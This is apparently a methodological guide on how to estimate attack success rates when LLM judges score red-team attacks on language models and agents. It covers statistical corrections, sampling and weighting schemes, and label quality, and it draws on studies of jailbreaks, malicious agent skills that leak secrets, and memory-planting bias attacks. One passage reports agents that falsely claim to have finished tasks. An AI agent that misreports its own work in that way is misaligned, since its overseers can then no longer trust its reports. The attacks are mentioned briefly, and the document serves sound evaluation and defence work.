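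estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on all attacks − judge's rate in the sample)

The simplest form sets λ to 1. PPI++ uses the value that minimises the variance. As *J* approaches zero, so does λ, which leaves only the human labels. For the example judge at 1% prevalence, λ is about 0.31. The next table gives approximate standard errors when humans label 500 random attacks and the judge labels a very large number.

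| Method | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 0.72 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 0.64 |
| Human labels alone | 0.44 |
| PPI++ | 0.38 |

At this prevalence, human labels alone are more precise than a Rogan-Gladen correction based on the same labels. Under a condition that Lee and colleagues derive, the corrected example judge is more precise than the labels alone only when between about 2.9% and 88% of attacks succeed. PPI++ does only slightly better than the labels alone because most of the judge's reported successes are false. All four figures are rough because only about five true successes are expected among the 500.

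According to Fiedler, simulations in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also favoured PPI++ over the Rogan-Gladen correction, especially for poor judges. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true lead of 4.8.

Lee and colleagues tested the Rogan-Gladen correction on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. It reduced the bias for all six models, and the 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide on average. Intervals that wide may be enough to compare win rates near 50%, but they would be useless for telling a 1% attack success rate from 3%.

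### When almost every attack succeeds

At high success rates, missed successes cause most of the error. If 99% of attacks succeed, the example judge gives a success rate of 89.1%, and about 91% of the attacks it labels as failures actually succeeded. The Rogan-Gladen correction depends mainly on sensitivity here. The correct sensitivity of 0.90 gives an estimate of 99%, but 0.89 gives an impossible 100.1% and 0.91 gives 97.9%. Changing the specificity from 0.98 to 0.97 moves the estimate by about 0.01 percentage points.

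Repeated attempts reduce this error because the judge has to recognise only one success per goal. If three attempts at a goal succeed and the judge's errors are independent, the example judge misses all three once in 1,000 times. The success rate per goal can then be nearly right even when the rate per attempt is ten percentage points too low.

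## Checking a judge when one outcome is rare

All the corrections in the previous section depend on human labels, and when successes are rare, most of the labels in a random sample go to failures. If 1% of attacks succeed, researchers have to label about 5,000 at random to find 50 successes. Even with 50, the estimate is imprecise: if the judge catches 45 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 79% to 96%. Researchers should therefore plan around the number of successes, not the total number of cases or a target for kappa. As AgreeStat argues, some targets for kappa's standard error cannot be met at any sample size.

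### Four ways to choose the cases

Researchers can find more successes by choosing which attacks to label, but the choice affects what they can estimate. In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 attacks succeeded. The judge flags 288 attacks, including 90 of the successes, and misses the other ten. A second judge marks another 300 attacks as doubtful, and these include eight of the ten missed successes. The next table shows what a sample of 500 human-labelled attacks would contain on average. In the last row, the researchers label 200 flagged attacks, 100 doubtful ones and 200 of the rest.

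| Sample of 500 | True successes | Missed successes | Observed agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5 | 0.5 | 97.9% | 0.46 |
| Half true successes, half true failures | 250 | 25 | 94.0% | 0.88 |
| Half flagged, half unflagged | 78 | 0.3 | 65.6% | 0.31 |
| Flagged, doubtful and the rest | 65 | 2.7 | 72.0% | 0.34 |

The judge is the same in every row, so readers can learn little about it from a kappa reported without a description of the sample. In a sample balanced on the reference label, kappa is again Youden's *J*. In a sample balanced on the verdict, kappa equals the share of flagged attacks that succeeded plus the share of unflagged attacks that failed, minus one. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) spread its labels evenly over a judge's scores, so it cautions that its agreement figures describe the validation sample and not the benchmark's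 raw output.

A random sample can estimate every quantity of interest, and it works well when successes are common. *SynChain* (2026), a study of attacks on agents that operate computers, drew 100 execution traces without regard to their outcome. Human reviewers who could not see the judge's verdicts agreed with it on 96 of them, and kappa was 0.911. All four errors were false successes, so the judge missed no true ones. These figures imply that either 32 or 64 of the attacks truly succeeded, which is enough to put the judge's sensitivity above about 91% or 95%, respectively. The paper found no significant evidence that the errors leaned in one direction (*p* = 0.125), but that is the lowest value four disagreements can produce, even when they all point the same way. The test needs at least six disagreements to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

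Balancing on the reference label gives the best estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which researchers can then use in a Rogan-Gladen correction. It also meets Krippendorff's requirement for variation. But nobody knows the reference labels in advance, and the 10,000 attacks contain only 100 successes. Any more have to come from elsewhere, such as a weaker model, where successes may be easier to recognise. Researchers also cannot take the successes from the attacks that the judge flagged, even if humans confirmed them, because that set would contain no missed successes and the judge's sensitivity on it would be 100% by construction.

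Balancing on the verdict is easier because the verdicts are already available, and it efficiently measures false successes, which cause most of the error in a low attack success rate. If researchers labelled all 288 flagged attacks, they would find that 198 had failed. The run contains roughly 9,900 true failures, so the false-success rate must be about 2%, and this figure would hardly change if the judge had missed 100 successes instead of ten. The design is much worse at finding missed successes, because a sample of 250 unflagged attacks would contain only 0.3 missed successes on average.

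Disagreement between judges is a good clue to where missed successes are. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, applied eight judges to the same 1,040 responses, and one of the researchers labelled every response by hand, finding 48 successes. The judges unanimously rejected 918 responses and unanimously accepted ten. They split on the other 112, which contained 39 of the 48 successes. A researcher labelling responses at random would have needed about 845 labels to find that many.

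One of the judges, Llama Guard 3, missed only three successes in total, so at most three were among the 918 rejected responses. Labelling the other 122 responses would therefore have found at least 45 of the 48 successes. Researchers know this only because someone labelled the whole set. Judges can make the same mistakes, so a study that uses disagreement to choose which cases to label should also label a random sample of the cases on which the judges agree.

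A judge's confidence score may also help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses it to divide responses into equal-sized groups, but these are too coarse when successes are rare. With ten groups, the top one would mix the example judge's 288 flagged attacks with 712 unflagged ones. Narrow groups just below the judge's threshold would be more useful.

According to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), dividing the cases into groups saves the most human effort when the judge is much more reliable in some groups than in others and the reliable group is large. A red-team run full of flat refusals probably meets both conditions.

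### Weighting the labels

Labels from an uneven sample must be weighted to represent the whole run. Each label's weight is the number of attacks it stands for, or one divided by the probability of selecting its attack. In the sample balanced on the judge's verdict, a flagged attack has a weight of 288/250, or 1.15, and an unflagged one has a weight of 9,712/250, or 38.8.

| | Average number in the sample | Weight | Estimate for the run |
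|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, succeeded | 78.1 | 1.15 | 90 |
| Flagged, failed | 171.9 | 1.15 | 198 |
| Unflagged, succeeded | 0.26 | 38.8 | 10 |
| Unflagged, failed | 249.7 | 38.8 | 9,702 |

The weighted counts give the population's kappa (0.46), sensitivity (90%) and specificity (98%). Without the weights, sensitivity would appear to be 99.7% and specificity 59%.

These are averages, including the 0.26 missed successes per sample. About 77% of samples would contain no missed successes, so the judge's sensitivity would appear to be 100%. If a sample contained one, that one would be weighted to count as 39, and the estimated sensitivity would drop to about 70%. Weighting makes the estimated number of successes right on average, but it cannot make up for having so few missed successes in the sample.

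Uneven sampling is still much better than random sampling for estimating the true success rate. With 500 labels, the standard error is about 0.43 percentage points for the random sample, 0.20 for the sample balanced on the verdict and 0.12 for the one that also uses the second judge.

Researchers in other fields already work this way. *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit* (2026) checked a language model that looked for names, racial descriptions and similar details in documents. The audit sampled short documents with probability 0.0384 and long ones with probability 0.00715, so each short document in the sample counts as about 26 short documents and each long one as about 140 long ones.

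*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes an audit that covered only the claims an automated checker had flagged, so it could not show how many wrong claims the checker had accepted. The researchers therefore gave 300 accepted claims to a second judge, which disagreed with 11. A clinician who could not see the verdicts reviewed all 11 and 89 of the other 289. Because the 89 stand in for all 289, each error among them counts as about 3.2 errors, while each error among the 11 counts as one.

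An inaccurate score for dividing the cases into groups makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains that the estimate is valid because researchers sample at random within each group and weight by group size. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) applies the same principle to online content, using a risk score to choose which items to label but never as a label. By contrast, one of the methods compared in *Metric Match* (2026) spreads the labels evenly over a judge's scores and calculates reliability directly from those labels. Without weights, the result applies to that artificial mix of scores.

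### An audit balanced on the verdict

*Defense-as-Skill* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a guard for AI agents that load "skills", packages of instructions and scripts for particular tasks. A malicious skill can make an agent leak secrets or damage files. One judge decided which attacks worked well enough to enter the dataset, and another measured the attack success rate in the final tests. For each judge, the researchers checked equal numbers of reported successes and failures.

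| Judge | Reported successes confirmed | Reported failures confirmed | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building the dataset | 88% | 100% | 94% |
| Final tests | 96% | 100% | 98% |

In every error, the judge reported a success when the attack had failed. Each agreement figure is the simple average of the two columns before it, so it would represent agreement across all of a judge's verdicts only if the judge reported success half the time. Kappa would be 0.88 and 0.96 in these samples.

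The audits covered 31.7% of the cases from building the dataset and 18.0% of those from the final tests. These shares match 100 out of 315 cases (15 tasks with 21 types of attack each) and 100 out of 555 (111 test attacks under five defences). If that is right, each audit checked 50 reported successes and 50 reported failures. Six of the 50 successes in the first audit were false, so the 95% interval for the share of false successes is about 5% to 24%. The dataset contains 206 "confirmed" attacks, so about 10 to 50 of them may never have worked.

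The judge's precision was 96% overall in the final tests, but it is lower for defences that let fewer attacks succeed, because precision falls as successes become rarer. In the paper's main results, the judge reported success in about 35% of cases across the five defences but only about 11% with the guard. If its false-success rate was the same throughout, a precision of 96% overall implies about 83% with the guard. The guard's true attack success rate would then be about 9%, and the judge's errors would have made the guard look slightly worse than it was.

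### When an audit finds no missed success

Neither audit found a missed success, but Yang and colleagues warn that this does not mean there were none. If a share *x* of unflagged attacks truly succeeded, the chance of finding none in *n* random checks is (1 − *x*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest share that the audit fails to rule out at 95% confidence:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*

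Suppose a judge flags 100 of 10,000 attempts, and humans check 50 of the other 9,900 without finding a success. The upper limit on the success rate among the unflagged attempts is then 5.8%, so up to about 576 successes could remain unseen. Even if all 100 flagged attempts were real successes, the true rate could be anything from 1% to 6.8%, and the judge's sensitivity could be as low as 15%. To lower the limit to ten unseen successes, researchers would have to check about 2,600 unflagged attempts and find no successes.

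The limit also holds only if reviewers choose the unflagged attempts at random. If they labeled whichever 50 were convenient, they could not use those labels to draw conclusions about the other 9,850.

*Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of judges that check answers against source documents, is a good example of how to report a zero count. Reviewers found that none of 25 apparent false alarms were genuine, and the paper gives an upper limit of about 12% for the true rate. It gives a similar limit, about 10%, for errors the judge may have missed.

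### Doubtful reference labels

The discussion so far assumes that the human labels are correct, and weighting cannot fix them if they are not. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) states that its weighted estimate is unbiased only for prevalence as the labelling instructions define it.

When successes are rare, a small labelling error can make a judge seem much less sensitive than it is. Suppose an annotator recognises every success but also labels 1% of failures as successes. Among 10,000 attacks with a true success rate of 1%, the annotator would add 99 false successes to the 100 real ones. The example judge would correctly reject nearly all of the 99, but each rejection would count as a miss. Its sensitivity would appear to be 46% instead of 90%, while its precision would barely change.

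Researchers can remove most of these errors by having a second person check every "success" label, about 200 in this case. They should do this whatever the judge's verdict was, because if they recheck only the labels the judge disagreed with, every change will favour the judge.

Some apparent judge errors arise because the judge and the labels measure different things. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, the labels recorded whether an answer repeated one particular false claim, but the judge could flag any error. Of the 25 apparent false alarms, 22 were real errors of another kind.

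People can also disagree about what counts as a success. Au and Noronha (2026), in *Beyond Social Pressure*, used philosophical arguments to try to make language models abandon a position, and GPT-4o judged whether the models had given in. Two people labelled 30 responses, and their kappa with each other was only 0.395. The judge's kappa with them was between 0.405 and 0.469. Au and Noronha conclude that ambiguity in borderline cases explains the judge's errors better than a systematic fault does.

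A simple model supports the first half of that conclusion. If two annotators are equally accurate, their errors are independent and the classes are about even, a kappa of 0.395 between them implies that each has a sensitivity and specificity of about 0.81. Even a perfect judge would then have a kappa of only 0.63 with either annotator. On the same assumptions, this judge's kappa with the truth would be between 0.64 and 0.75, at least as high as the annotators'.

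The evidence against a systematic fault is weaker. With 30 responses, the 95% interval for the annotators' kappa is roughly 0.06 to 0.73. Across all 152 responses, the judge marked the model as giving in on 22 responses where the main annotator said it had held its position, and made the opposite error on 12. That imbalance could be chance, or the judge could be overstating how often models give in. If the annotators cannot agree, they need a clearer definition of success, because a larger sample will not settle the question.

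Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JailMeter*, report much better agreement. Three annotators judged whether responses to jailbreaks gave a complete answer to the harmful question, and their Fleiss' kappa was 0.86 on 100 cases. The cases were a random sample from a set of 330, but the researchers had already removed responses with refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry". The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that 73 of the 330 (22%) were successes.

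If the 100 cases had the same mix, the annotators disagreed on about seven of them. Leaving out the refusals did not inflate kappa, since adding an equal number of refusals that everyone labelled correctly would raise it slightly, to about 0.88. The 22% share of successes affects kappa much more. If annotators with the same error rates labelled equally difficult responses of which only 1% were successes, their kappa would be about 0.27, assuming that they err equally often on both classes and independently of each other.

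The 0.86 is therefore good evidence that other people could reproduce the labels in this dataset, but it does not show that they could reliably pick out a few successes among thousands of evasive answers from a well-defended model.

### Replacing judgment with an execution check

Some tests, such as Anthropic's browser tests, can avoid these disputes because a successful attack changes something that a program can inspect.

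Reading what the agent wrote is a poor substitute for checking the environment. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that claimed to have completed an ordinary task when the state of the environment showed they had not. In some parts of one benchmark, agents made this false claim in 45% to 48% of their failures. The paper tested five language-model judges with five prompts, and none scored above 0.65 on a measure where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Simple classifiers based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many false claims for the same amount of human review. The paper recommends using such classifiers to choose which cases to review, and checking the environment directly when more is at stake.

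A program that only searches the response for certain words is not an execution check. In *Agentic Security* (2026), a scorer labeled many responses as successful jailbreaks, but most were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper puts the typical sensitivity of such scorers at about 0.9 and their false-success rate at about 0.3. If 1% of attacks succeed, only about 3% of the responses these scorers label as successes would be real ones.

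Execution checks detect only the outcomes their author anticipated. A check that looks for a file sent by email will miss one uploaded to a website. A broken check can also report a 0% attack success rate against a system with no defences. Researchers can test a check by planting attacks that are known to succeed in several different ways and confirming that it catches them. Harmful text usually leaves no change in the environment to inspect, so someone still has to judge the response.

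### What a report on a judge should contain

The full table of counts, with true and false successes and true and false failures, is the most useful item because readers can calculate every coefficient from it. Two of the judges tested by Wan and colleagues had the same kappa of 0.65. One missed 16 successes and reported 16 false ones, so the attack success rate it measured, 4.6%, matched the human labels. The other missed 21 and reported six false ones, so it measured a rate of 3.2%.

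The report should also state how many cases were in each group, how many of them humans labelled, how the researchers selected those cases, and whether the annotators could see the judge's verdict. If the sampling was uneven, it should give both the raw and the weighted counts. It should also define success and give the judge's model version, prompt and cut-off. When Wan and colleagues counted only the highest score on a five-point scale as a success, instead of any score of three or more, the attack success rate measured with the same judge fell from 4.6% to 1.3%.

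Sensitivity, specificity and precision should each have a confidence interval, including an upper limit on the error rate where an audit found no errors. Overall accuracy can hide a useless judge even when successes are fairly common. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, a method based on Llama Guard caught none of the 73 successes but had an accuracy of 77.9%, higher than the 75.2% of a method that caught 73% of them.

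The report should break the judge's errors down by system and by type of attack. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026), a study of attacks that plant biased opinions through social media posts, checked 5,160 verdicts by hand. In its main tests, agreement ranged from 98.5% for advertisements to 89.9% for opinions about celebrities, and 265 of the 301 errors were neutral answers that the judge had labelled biased.

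Wan and colleagues found another case in which such differences reversed a comparison between models. The attack succeeded about equally often against Llama 2 (4.2%) and Llama 3 (5.0%) by their human labels. The HarmBench classifier made Llama 3 look safer, at 1.9% compared with 4.4% for Llama 2, because it missed 16 of the 26 successes against Llama 3. Fourteen of the missed successes were responses to requests for misinformation. OpenAI's moderation tool made Llama 3 look more vulnerable, at 7.7% compared with 3.5% for Llama 2. It wrongly flagged 34 of Llama 3's responses, 32 of which were apparently refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.
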